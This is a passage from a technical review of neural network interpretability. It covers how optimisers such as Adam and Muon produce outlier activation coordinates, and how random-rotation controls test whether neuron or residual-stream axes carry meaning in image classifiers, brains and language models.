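SOAP also moves Adam off the native axes, but instead of using a random rotation, it runs AdamW along axes calculated from the accumulated gradients of each weight matrix. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024), switching from AdamW to SOAP in a 125-million-parameter model with LayerNorm reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80.

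They first compute the root mean square of each coordinate over all inputs and then take the uncentred kurtosis of these values, so their kurtosis is not comparable with that reported by Kaul and colleagues. Their kurtosis is 1, not 3, when all coordinates are equally strong, and its maximum is the width of the stream.

Raising Adam's constant ε, which makes it more like gradient descent, also reduced outliers. In the same 125-million-parameter model, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6. In a 7-billion-parameter model, kurtosis averaged over 600 with the ordinary setting and peaked below 10 with the larger ε. But the 7-billion-parameter model learned much more slowly with the larger ε, so part of that reduction could come from slower learning. Lower learning rates also reduced outliers.

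SGD and Adam converge at similar rates on an image classifier without attention, so He and colleagues used one to compare the optimisers without a large difference in training speed. SGD still produced weaker outliers. This result and the SGD models that matched or beat Adam's loss make training speed an unlikely explanation for the whole difference. A more serious gap is that the SGD language models had at most 130 million parameters, and the evidence for larger models comes from rotated versions of Adam and from Muon.

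### Muon removes outliers only with other changes

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, found that replacing Adam with Muon was not enough to prevent outliers, even though Muon doesn't rescale coordinates separately. They trained Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon.

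Adam still trained the embeddings, as is usual. When Muon trained them too, excess kurtosis fell to 361. This model kept its separate normalisation gains, which tie the network to the native coordinates under any optimiser.

Their final method keeps Adam for the embeddings because this is faster, but makes two other changes. The normalisation layers have only one learned scale, and learned matrices are added between the embeddings and the stream and before the unembedding. These matrices start out orthogonal, so Adam no longer trains the embeddings along the axes of the stream. Either change alone reduced excess kurtosis only to 67 or 703, depending on the change. Together they reduced it to 0.04, with a perplexity of 11.2 compared with 11.4 for Adam. A run on one trillion tokens also stayed free of outliers.

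A single coordinate-dependent component can produce outliers even if an optimiser without preferred axes trains most of the weights. Park and colleagues suggest that outliers formed at one point in the network spread through the rest of it.

Recent language models trained with Muon include GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) found that, of 28 leading language models, all those with a disclosed optimiser used some form of Adam or Muon, and that Adam still trained the bias terms in Muon runs. A Muon-trained model with Adam-trained embeddings and the usual normalisation gains is more like the configuration with an excess kurtosis of 1,575 than the one with 0.04. Knowing a model's main optimiser is therefore not enough to tell whether it has outlier coordinates.

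Direct comparisons from 2026 are limited. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found much sparser activations in models trained with AdamW than in models trained with Muon. This fits the pattern, although sparse activations need not include extreme ones. The choice of optimizer matters less in fine-tuning than in the original training. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) fine-tuned models on eight benchmarks and found lower activation kurtosis with Muon on four, with Adam on two, and practically no difference on the other two.

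Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026), in *S2D*, took an image encoder trained at length with AdamW and fine-tuned it with Muon. Large outliers remained in the output of an MLP's first matrix. A similar result in the residual stream would be unsurprising, because an optimiser without preferred axes has no particular tendency to rotate an existing outlier off its axis.

### How Adam keeps a coordinate large

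In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) measured how the optimiser sustains massive activations, extreme coordinate values that appear at a few tokens, typically the first one in a text. Such a token is often an attention sink, meaning it receives a large share of attention but carries little content.

Let w be the weights that write to one coordinate of the stream and g their gradient. AdamW's weight decay shrinks w at a rate proportional to a constant λ, while the loss can push w to grow. The relative strength of that push is

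G = −⟨w, g⟩ / ‖w‖²,

where ⟨w, g⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the optimiser used the plain gradient, the weights would grow when G is above λ and shrink when it is below.

In Pythia-410m, a language model with 410 million parameters, G was about 0.0001 for the large coordinates, far below the decay constant of 0.01. Replacing g with Adam's rescaled gradient raised G above 0.01 for these coordinates, but G stayed near zero for randomly chosen ones. Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so a tiny but persistent gradient can outweigh the decay.

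This explains how large coordinates persist, but not why particular ones end up large. Coordinates that stayed large had similar values of G to those that later collapsed. Three training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds had no overlap in their three largest coordinates. In the run that McClendon and colleagues followed closely, the eventual top three had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. One would expect these results if Adam treats the native axes differently from other directions but does not favour any particular axis.

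Weight decay has no preferred axes, but it affects the size of the outlier values. In a 51-million-parameter model, the peak of the largest activation was roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), where λ is the weight decay coefficient, so quadrupling λ roughly halved the peak.

### A large direction and the axis it lies on

An outlier coordinate combines two facts: the activations have a large component in some direction, and that direction lies along an axis. Only the second depends on the basis. An identity used by He and colleagues separates them. If x₁, …, xₙ are the vectors of n tokens, and xₐᵢ is coordinate i of token a, then

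Σₐ,ᵦ (xₐ·xᵦ)² = Σᵢ,ⱼ (Σₐ xₐᵢxₐⱼ)².

A rotation leaves the left-hand side unchanged because it preserves dot products. On the right, the terms with i = j determine their version of kurtosis, and the terms with i ≠ j measure how strongly different coordinates vary together. Rotating the axes can therefore only change how the total is split between these two groups.

In the extreme case, all tokens have the same vector. The kurtosis is then d if the vector lies along one of the d axes and 1 if its entries are all equal, even though the tokens are equally similar in both cases. Trained models come close to this extreme. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW, the layer whose kurtosis peaked above 1,000 also had the most similar tokens, with an average cosine similarity that peaked above 0.8.

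The same distinction applies to the size of the largest activation. In the 130-million-parameter models of Kaul and colleagues, it was 432 with Adam and 43.5 with OrthoAdam. This roughly tenfold drop could occur even if the large direction were still there but spread over many coordinates. If the stream has 768 coordinates, as in the smallest GPT-2, randomly rotating a single value of 432 leaves about 432/√768 ≈ 16 in a typical coordinate and about 50 in the largest. SGD with momentum gave a maximum of only 17.8, so its activations were probably smaller overall as well.

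Architecture strongly influences the large direction, even under Adam. He and colleagues removed the normalisation before each block and made other changes to keep training stable. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW, the peak kurtosis fell from over 600 to under 10 at the same loss. They conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalisation before each block and an optimiser that rescales each coordinate separately.

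Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, propose that a model can vary the large values to control how strongly a block receives the rest of the vector. Under RMSNorm, one large coordinate shrinks all the others. For example, if 767 coordinates have a typical size of 1 and another has a value of 100, the root mean square is 3.7, and the ordinary coordinates shrink to about a quarter of their size.

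A large component in any direction would shrink the others equally well during normalisation, but a separate gain for each coordinate makes it easier to scale that component back down if it lies along an axis. In one model, coordinate 304 was large for almost every token, and its normalisation gain fell as low as 0.004. The coordinate could therefore shrink the others without passing much of its own value to the next block. Separate gains can't be the whole reason outliers align with axes, since outliers also form under Adam when all coordinates share one scale.

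Qiu and colleagues tested the proposed function by giving models another way to rescale. In a model with 2 billion parameters, a gate in the attention blocks lowered the largest activation from 6,000 to 2,800, and a second gate after each normalisation lowered it to 430. The loss improved slightly both times, from 1.964 to 1.957 and then to 1.951. Capping the original model's activations at 100, however, made training diverge. All of these models were trained with Adam, so Adam doesn't inevitably produce activations in the thousands.

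### Large values are not meanings

A coordinate that has nearly the same large value whatever the text is about can't be used to distinguish one input from another. Kaul and colleagues therefore suspect that outlier coordinates are by-products of the optimiser and represent no meaningful feature. But they can still have a function. In an early checkpoint of Pythia-410m, McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates from the sink token one at a time, and attention to that token fell by only 0.004 to 0.015. Removing the top three together reduced it by 0.08, so the coordinates partly substitute for one another.

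The models that Park and colleagues trained without outliers still had attention sinks, but their large values were spread over many coordinates. Similarly, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that in 7-billion-parameter models trained with different optimisation settings, the size of massive activations varied largely independently of both perplexity and attention sinks.

A basis can also be privileged when outliers are weak. The second gate in the models of Qiu and colleagues multiplies each coordinate of the normalised vector separately. This lowers the largest activations, but it also privileges the native coordinates by design, because the gate doesn't commute with rotation. Extreme values are therefore a poor guide to whether the ordinary coordinates carry content.

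### One coordinate can dominate a layer's average

Suppose a stream has 1,280 coordinates. All but one are Gaussian with a variance of 1, and the last has the value a. Inserting the expected sums into the formula for uncentred kurtosis gives approximately

1,280 × (3 × 1,279 + a⁴) / (1,279 + a²)².

| Value of the last coordinate | Kurtosis | Participation ratio | Its share of the squared length |
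|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 427 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.4 | 381 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 74 | 17 | 24% |
| 100 | 1,006 | 1.3 | 89% |

The other 1,279 coordinates are the same in every row, and without the outlier the kurtosis is always 3. Someone comparing networks from the first and last rows could conclude that the one from the last row represents information in far fewer coordinates, even though the two differ in only one coordinate.

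Averaging over tokens doesn't solve this. If the first of 256 tokens has a kurtosis of 1,006 and the other 255 have a kurtosis of 3, which gives no sign of a privileged basis, the mean is 6.9 and the median is 3.

In Pythia-410m, McClendon and colleagues found that the three largest coordinates' share of the sink token's squared length grew from 55 per cent at step 16,000 to 99 per cent at the end of training. For a given share, the participation ratio is highest when the three are equal, so it was at most about 3/0.55² = 9.9 at step 16,000 and 3/0.99² = 3.1 at the end, regardless of the values of the other coordinates.

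The average of per-neuron scores depends on how the neurons are weighted. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 400 that a token's position explains completely, while the other 1,279 each have a variance of 1 that position doesn't explain at all. If every coordinate gets equal weight, the average variance explained is 0.08 per cent. Dividing the total explained variance by the total variance gives 24 per cent.

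Equal weighting limits how much one coordinate can shift a layer's average if the score has a fixed range, as variance explained does, but not if it has no upper limit, as with a neuron's kurtosis. A coordinate that is active on only one input in 10,000 has a kurtosis of about 10,000. If the layer's other 1,279 coordinates have a kurtosis of 3, it raises the average to 10.8.

Changes over training are just as easy to misread. In one layer of McClendon and colleagues' 51-million-parameter model, the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median rose to about 400. The largest coordinate peaked near step 20,000 and then shrank, but the ratio kept rising because the median shrank faster.

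## How can one test whether a score depends on the neuron basis?

The most direct test is a rotation control, which applies a random rotation to the recorded activations and computes the score again. Since a rotation preserves distances and everything a linear readout can extract, any change in the score must be due to the choice of axes.

### Native, random and best axes

Let X be a matrix with one row for each input and one column for each neuron. A full control has four steps.

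1. Compute the score on X, in the native axes.
2. Compute it on XQ for many random rotations Q. To draw one, fill a square matrix with independent Gaussian numbers, then make its columns perpendicular to one another and of length 1. Every orientation is then equally likely.
3. Compute it on partial rotations XQ^α, with α between 0 and 1. A rotation in many dimensions turns a set of perpendicular planes, each by its own angle θ, and Q^α turns each plane by αθ instead.
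4. Search for the rotation with the highest score on training data, and compute its score on data that the search did not use.

An ordinary gradient step would make Q non-orthogonal, so de Varda and colleagues write Q as the matrix exponential of a matrix S with Sᵀ = −S. Every such S gives a valid rotation, and S = 0 gives the native axes, where their search begins. A search that stops too early therefore ends near the native axes and makes their score look closer to the best than it is. The same native axes are used for every feature, so the fairest comparison is with one rotation fitted to all the features together. Using a shared rotation made almost no difference to the best score in their language models.

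If the native axes had no special relation to the data, their score would be like that of one more random rotation. The probability that it exceeds the scores of all R random rotations would then be 1/(R + 1), which is 9 per cent for ten rotations and 1 per cent for 99.

Partial rotations show how quickly the score changes as the basis rotates. For a random rotation in many dimensions, the angles θ spread almost evenly over the full circle, so the average cosine between a native axis and its partly rotated version is sin(πα)/(πα), which is still 0.64 at α = 0.5. A score that drops to its random level at a tiny α probably depends on exact zeros. One example is the number of silent neurons in a ReLU layer, since even a tiny rotation makes nearly all the zeros non-zero.

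The random and best scores form a scale on which to place the native one:

(native − random) / (best − random).

In the idealised modular-addition layer described earlier, one frequency explained 100 per cent of a neuron's variance and about 46 per cent of a random direction's. If the neurons of a similar layer averaged 60 per cent, and the best rotation still reached 100, the neurons' score would be only (60 − 46)/(100 − 46) = 26 per cent of the way from the random score to the best score.

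| Pattern | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Native close to random, best higher | High-scoring directions exist, but the neurons are no closer to them than chance |
| Native above random, best higher still | Partial basis alignment |
| Native close to best, both above random | The neurons are about as specialised as any perpendicular axes could be |
| Native below random | The activity lies away from the neuron axes, as in some of Bird's autoencoders |
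| All three equal | The score cannot detect alignment in this layer |

The last pattern can follow from the formula alone. Suppose a score adds up the variance that one fixed feature explains in all neurons and divides it by their total variance. Rotation cannot change this score, because both sums measure squared lengths. To detect alignment, the score has to use the best feature for each neuron or the best neuron for each feature.

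Even a clear gap between scores on the native axes and scores on random axes is evidence only of basis alignment. If the layer's architecture doesn't favour any particular axes, the gap reflects how training arranged the weights, not the function they compute.

### Choices that change the result

Centring matters for scores computed across neurons. If all n neurons of a ReLU layer have the constant value 1, the participation ratio is n, but a random rotation lowers it to about (n + 2)/3. Random directions then look more specialised than the neurons, even though the activity never varies. Subtracting each neuron's mean before the rotation removes this effect. Single-neuron scores based on kurtosis or variance explained already subtract the mean.

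The scale of the coordinates can matter more. In the previous section's example, a token's position explained one of 1,280 coordinates, and that coordinate had 400 times the variance of the others. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, a random rotation raises the average variance explained from 0.08 to about 18 per cent, because every new coordinate contains some of the large one. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before rotating keeps the average at 0.08 per cent. It also removes the arbitrary neuron scales of ReLU and gated layers. But nearly inactive neurons then count as much as active ones.

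Extreme inputs need separate treatment because one of them can dominate a correlation across inputs. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence, and also the last if it was punctuation or a special token. The activation vectors for these tokens were orders of magnitude longer than the rest and had inflated the results.

A score that looks for a match should usually ignore the sign of the match. The coordinates of a rotated layer are equally likely to point either way, but native neurons may share a sign. In late layers of GPT-2 XL, every unit had the same sign along one shared direction, so matching by signed correlation gave the rotated axes an advantage. De Varda and colleagues matched by absolute correlation and applied the sign from the training data to the test data.

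Choosing the best match and scoring it on the same inputs inflates the score by chance. With 1,000 neurons of pure noise and 100 inputs, the neuron that best matches a given feature typically has an absolute correlation of about 0.33 with it. On new inputs, that neuron's correlation averages zero. The search for the best rotation can overfit far more, since a rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters. The inputs used for choosing should therefore be separate from those used for scoring, and related inputs, such as sentences from the same passage, should stay in the same set.

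Finally, the test must not apply a second ReLU after the rotation. Rotating the hidden vector (0, 1) by 45 degrees gives (−0.71, 0.71), with a participation ratio of 2. A second ReLU would change this to (0, 0.71), deleting half of the vector's squared length and bringing the ratio back to 1. It would also raise the kurtosis of a Gaussian coordinate from 3 to 5.4. The rotated axes would look specialised because of the extra ReLU, and the test would no longer compare the same activity in different axes. Rotating before the layer's own ReLU is not an alternative, as the rotate-and-retrain experiments showed.

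### Random directions can look as meaningful as neurons

The case for such controls grew out of a dispute about image classifiers. Researchers often described a unit by looking at the images that activated it most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues did the same for random directions. If φ(x) is the activation vector for image x, unit i has the value φ(x)·eᵢ, where eᵢ is its axis, and the value along a random direction v is φ(x)·v. They ranked held-out images by each value, first in a classifier of handwritten digits and then in AlexNet, an early deep classifier of photographs.

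The top images for a random direction had as much in common as those for a single unit. For example, the top images for one random direction in the digit classifier were digits with a round upper stroke. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the neuron axes were no better than random ones for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning was in the space as a whole.

Their evidence was visual and covered only the strongest activations. That is a weak test if a layer groups similar images together. If the images form ten tight clusters, one for each digit, then along almost any direction one cluster lies furthest out and supplies all the top images. These top images would look alike whether or not the neurons were special.

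### Counting concepts instead of looking at images

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced inspection with a count. They used images with labels for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5 per cent of all image locations. They then compared the region above the threshold with the region labelled as a given concept:

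IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region),

with both counts summed over the dataset. A unit counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if this ratio was above 0.04. The layer's score was the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

The rotation control used the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. A random rotation reduced the number of detected concepts by 80 per cent, and larger partial rotations reduced it more than smaller ones. If interpretable directions were common throughout the space, rotation should have changed which concepts were detected but left their number about the same.

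The comparison slightly favours the neurons, because it counts only detections at the positive end of each axis. A ReLU neuron has no negative end, but a rotated coordinate does and might detect a concept there. Since both ends of a random axis are statistically alike, counting the negative end too could at most double the expected count. The loss would still be about 60 per cent, so this bias cannot explain the result.

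Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on scenes and on objects, and the count fell in both. They also found cases that help explain the earlier impression. For example, the images that most strongly activated one rotated direction consistently showed heads, but across the whole dataset the direction matched the label "head" less well than the best single unit did.

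The rotation hardly affected how well the layer could support classification. Zhou and colleagues took a network with 50.3 per cent accuracy, froze the layers up to the last pooling layer and retrained the rest. Accuracy rose to 51.9 per cent without a rotation and to 51.7 per cent with one. Retraining worked here because the rotation came after the ReLU, where the next layer can undo it.

The count still depends on the list of concepts, since a unit that detects something outside the list isn't counted. It also depends on the layer's width. In a version of AlexNet without its fully connected layers, tripling the last convolutional layer to 768 units produced many more detected concepts at similar accuracy. A raw count is therefore a poor way to compare layers of different sizes, and each layer needs its own control.

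Batch normalisation also lowered the count, although accuracy was slightly higher with it (50.5 per cent) than without it (about 50.0 per cent). Zhou and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the axes, but they did not test this. Their suggestion isn't obviously right, because batch normalisation rescales each unit separately and so does not treat all axes alike. However, the lower count resembles the fall in class selectivity that Morcos and colleagues found.

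### Taking the ReLU away

If the fall in concepts comes from the nonlinearity, it should disappear in a layer without one. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first was an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU to the sum at the end of each residual block. The second was the same design retrained without that ReLU. The third was a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that also has no activation function there.

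Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units in the ordinary ResNet-50. The number stayed about the same in the modified ResNet-50 and rose in the ConvNeXt. Comparing the two ResNets is more informative, because the ConvNeXt differs from them in many other ways. That comparison supports the view that neurons align with concepts because of the elementwise nonlinearity. It also fits Bird's finding that when the activation function's preferred directions change, representations change to match.

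Both networks without the ReLU started with far fewer interpretable units, so their counts could not fall as far. This cannot explain why a count would rise, as it also did in a convolutional layer inside a block of the modified ResNet. A few high-variance channels may carry recognisable concepts. A rotation without prior scaling would spread these channels over many coordinates, several of which could then pass the threshold. Alternatively, the activity might lie away from the axes. Repeating the control with standardised channels would help to separate the two explanations.

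### Do independently trained networks share axes?

One can compare a network's neurons with those of another network instead of with a list of labelled concepts. If training pushes neurons towards particular axes, neurons in separately trained networks should respond alike, and rotating one network's activations should make them match less closely.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a score for this that works even if the networks have different numbers of neurons. Let xᵢ and yⱼ be the responses of neuron i in the first network and neuron j in the second to the same inputs. The score is

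s = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where the weights Pᵢⱼ cannot be negative. The weights of each neuron add up to 1/Nₓ in the first network and 1/Nᵧ in the second, where Nₓ and Nᵧ are the numbers of neurons. If the networks are equally wide, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching. Otherwise, a neuron can divide its weight among several partners.

A simpler score matches each neuron to its best partner, even if other neurons have the same partner, so a wide network can match many different networks well. Suppose two networks have three neurons each, with nothing in common, and a third has copies of all six. The simpler score gives both small networks a perfect match with the large one, while soft matching gives 0.5. de Varda and colleagues use the simpler score in a rotation control, where this flaw matters less because rotating a layer doesn't change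 its width.

Khosla and Williams compared networks with different random starting weights, different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16), and different training images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). In each case, they found that alignment was highest in the native axes and fell gradually as they rotated one network, in both early and late convolutional layers. The axes of these networks are therefore more closely aligned than expected by chance.

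Brown and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their neuron-matching experiment, the correlation between matched neurons was far from 1 at every width, and for most widths it was lower than in untrained networks.

Both findings can be true because they have different baselines. Suppose each of 256 independent neurons in one network has a correlation of 0.5 with its partner in another. After a random rotation, the best matches would average less than 0.1. This rotation control would give clear evidence of shared axes, but matched neurons in the original basis would share only 25 per cent of their variance, far too little to call the networks reordered copies of each other. This example does not require the correlation to grow with width.

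The high match between untrained networks is harder to interpret. A few broad properties of an image, such as brightness, might drive many neurons in a random network, making it easy to find a correlated partner. Rotating the activations could test this. If untrained networks match equally well in rotated axes, their high correlations are not evidence of shared neuron axes. Brown and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones, but not with rotated copies of the trained networks.

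They did rule out another apparent sign of convergence. Other researchers had found that, after matching the neurons of two networks, interpolating between their weights did less damage in wider networks. Brown and colleagues showed that the damage also shrinks with width without matching. Averaging in random weights also did less damage to wider networks, so part of the improvement comes from tolerance to noise.

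Two networks can match more closely when they share early layers. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks in which the second kept the first's early blocks frozen and learned the rest from new random weights. Sharing two blocks was enough to raise the matched correlation considerably in ConvNeXts and vision transformers. The residual connections may carry the axes of the frozen blocks forward, giving later layers a common starting point that independently trained networks lack.

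### Shared axes in vision and hearing

It is still unclear why independent networks agree. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes shared axes to the constraints of the task. The general idea is that a hard task has fewer good solutions, so networks that learn it are more likely to find similar ones. According to de Varda and colleagues, the theory extends this to single units if the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately.

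Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether particular axes help a network. They trained 180 image classifiers, rewarding either high or low soft-matching similarity to one layer of a reference network. For every layer, the networks rewarded for high similarity were more accurate on CIFAR-10, and the difference was larger for deeper layers. This is weaker evidence about axes than it appears, because soft matching also responds to the overall geometry of the activations. A network could lower its similarity by discarding useful information instead of rotating its axes. A better test would hold a rotation-invariant similarity constant while varying how well the axes align.

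In brains, one can test whether response patterns at single recording sites match across individuals. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found consistent axes across individuals, across artificial networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense. They also report that the native axes need fewer active neurons and less downstream wiring, and that they improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints.

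Some of this work uses brain scans, whose units are voxels, small volumes of tissue that each contain very many neurons. Agreement between voxels shows that populations of that size respond consistently, but not that individual neurons do. Comparing a basis-dependent score with a rotation-invariant one can still be useful at this scale. When Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with scans of four people viewing 1,000 images, linear prediction ranked all the combinations of network and brain region similarly, but soft matching ranked convolutional networks above transformers in the ventral visual stream, a pathway involved in recognising objects.

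In a 2026 article on vision and hearing, Khosla and colleagues also measured where native axes fall on the scale between random rotations and the best rotation. De Varda and colleagues report that the native axes of sensory cortex and of convolutional networks were much closer to the best rotation than those of language models.

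## Do single residual-stream coordinates carry meaning in language models?

De Varda and colleagues ran the rotation control on the residual stream of language models, where the architecture gives no coordinate a special role. They found that the native coordinates match other models, brain responses and linguistic features slightly better than randomly rotated ones, but not as well as the best rotation. They call such coordinates "partially canonical".

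### Other models, brains and linguistic features

The twelve models have between 124 million and 3 billion parameters and come from six families: GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Pythia and Mamba. Mamba uses a running state instead of attention to carry information through a text. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the residual-stream vectors of its tokens, so each coordinate had one value per sentence. They then paired each target unit, such as a coordinate of another model, with its best match among these coordinates. The score is the average correlation of these pairs on held-out sentences.

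The first targets were other language models given the same 627 sentences. Each pair consisted of Pythia-160M and either one of the other eleven models or a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. The average correlation was 0.27 in the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a difference of 0.021 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The correlation was higher in the native axes in all 12 pairs.

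The two Pythia models matched better than any other pair, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score by a similar amount. McCann's comparison of Pythia runs left open whether different seeds mix the coordinates or only reorder them and flip their signs. If seeds only reordered and flipped them, matched coordinates would correlate almost perfectly, which they clearly don't at 160 million parameters.

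The second target was the human brain, with each target unit a voxel in the frontal and temporal regions that respond to language. Nine people had read the sentences in a scanner, in two experiments. Random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 (about 17 per cent) in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 (about 27 per cent) in the other. The correlation fell for all twelve models in both experiments. The correlations are low partly because the scans are noisy. Even among the most reliable voxels, responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only 0.089 and 0.131 on average. If responses were averaged over about three sessions, a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of roughly 0.5.

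The third target was a set of linguistic features, covered by five tasks. Three use pairs of texts, only one of which is correct, to test the inflection of invented words (the Wug test), twelve kinds of grammatical rule (BLiMP), and category membership, as in "caterpillars, and other insects" against "caterpillars, and other gems". The other two use people's ratings of 13,372 words, one for six senses such as sight and touch, and the other for pleasantness, arousal and feeling of control.

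| Feature set | Native minus random | Range over four depths | Models with a positive difference | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words | 0.038 | 0.019–0.084 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 0.013–0.027 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Categories | 0.046 | 0.019–0.068 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 0.042–0.066 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 0.019–0.046 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

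The differences in the second column are averages over layers, which hide some variation. In the last layer, for example, the gap for invented words was more than twice its average. The gap was positive in all 32 combinations of the eight targets and four depths, and statistically significant in 28, so averaging doesn't create the effect. Among the grammar tasks, the gap seemed larger for rules about word forms, such as agreement, than for rules that concern only sentence structure.

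### How much is "partially"?

The native correlation of 0.27 between models corresponds to about 7 per cent of shared variance, and the random-axis correlation of 0.25 to about 6 per cent. Random axes reach more than nine-tenths of the native correlation because the matching procedure picks the best of hundreds of axes, and because broad properties such as a sentence's length or topic probably affect many directions at once. A coordinate's raw correlation with a unit of another model is therefore almost no evidence that the coordinate itself is special.

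The best rotation did better than the native axes for every model and every target. For a single feature, the rotation only has to align one axis with the direction that best predicts the feature, which is the direction a linear probe finds. The five feature sets contain 23 quantities, so a stream with hundreds of dimensions has more than enough axes for each to get its own. The large gap between the native and best scores therefore means that a linear readout recovers these features far better than any single native coordinate does.

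In the brain data, the native axes come closer to the best rotation. With all the voxels in the language regions included, the random, native and best scores were 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in one experiment and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the other. In both experiments, the native score is about a third of the way from random to best.

These averages don't show whether all coordinates are slightly aligned or a few are strongly aligned. An average gain of 0.021 could come from a gain of 0.021 for every target unit, or from a gain of 0.42 for one unit in twenty and none for the rest. "Partially canonical" would describe both cases, but only the second would justify looking for individually meaningful coordinates. The distribution of gains across target units would show which case holds.

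There is good evidence for a small, consistent effect, but the reported p-values, one of which is below 10⁻⁶⁰, overstate that evidence. The test that produced this p-value measured whether the score falls steadily across eleven levels of rotation. All eleven levels use the same random rotations, so neighbouring scores are far from independent. Agreement across the models is better evidence, although all the models were given the same sentences and every pair of models compared includes Pythia-160M.

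Outlier coordinates could also produce a gap. Suppose one of 768 coordinates has 400 times the variance of each of the others. After a random rotation, it contributes about a third of the variance of every new axis, which lowers the axes' correlations with targets unrelated to the outlier by about 19 per cent. This drop is as large as the one in the first brain experiment, and it can occur even if none of the ordinary coordinates are aligned with anything.

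De Varda and colleagues standardised every coordinate after splitting the data, which prevents this as long as they rotated afterwards. They left out the first tokens, so their main conclusions apply only to ordinary tokens. Matching by signed correlation puts the native axes of GPT-2 XL at a disadvantage, and it made the gap in the second brain experiment marginal.

Averaging over tokens also limits the conclusions. A coordinate that rises by 10 at one word of a 15-word sentence changes the sentence average by only 0.67, so differences in topic or length can easily obscure it. The gap for single tokens could be larger or smaller than the gap for whole sentences. The word ratings mostly avoid this problem because the researchers averaged only over the tokens of the rated word.

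### Reading a feature from fewer coordinates

A feature could be spread over several coordinates and still use far fewer of them than a random direction would. To test this, de Varda and colleagues fitted a ridge regression from each layer's standardised activations to each feature. Ridge regression chooses weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²,

where y contains the feature's values and X the activations. If we replace X with XQ, for a rotation Q, the solution changes from w to Qᵀw. The predictions and the penalty stay the same, so only the distribution of the weights over the axes changes.

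They measured this distribution's excess kurtosis, which is close to 0 for a randomly rotated weight vector. In all twelve models, the native weights had higher kurtosis than the rotated ones, for both the correct-or-incorrect tasks and the word ratings. Some axes therefore matter more to the readout than they would in a random basis.

Coordinates with small weights can still matter when kurtosis is high. Suppose a tenth of the weights are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 and the rest are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The excess kurtosis is 5.3, but the second group still carries half of the total squared weight. De Varda and colleagues also fitted the regression themselves, so it doesn't show that later layers of the model read the feature from the same coordinates. They suggest that reading it this way could reduce interference between features, but they did not test this.

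### The gap grows during training

An untrained model should show no gap between native and random axes, on average, if its initial weights favour no direction. De Varda and colleagues measured the gap at 29 points during training, in Pythia models of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each point they compared two models of the same size trained from different seeds.

Before training, the average gap was 0.003, with a confidence interval that included zero. After 143,000 steps it was 0.014, and it had grown in all five model sizes. The largest increase came after about step 30,000, or 60 billion tokens, and the gap was still growing when training ended. Basis alignment in the residual stream therefore comes mostly from training.

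In the four larger sizes, the native score peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, then fell and only partly recovered, as did the random and best scores. In the two largest models, the score from a comparison based only on similarities between sentences, which does not depend on the choice of axes, kept rising. The two models' geometry was becoming more alike while their coordinates matched less well than at the peak. A researcher who tracked only the native score could mistake its fall for a loss of specialisation, when the native axes were gaining an advantage over random ones.

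### Why a hard task can fix neurons but not residual coordinates

Yamins and Nayebi's *Contravariance Theory* attributes shared axes to the constraints of the task. Two networks are weakly aligned if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) converts one network's activations into the other's, and strongly aligned if their individual axes match up to order and scale. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after a nonlinearity, they must be strongly aligned on every axis that the task uses.

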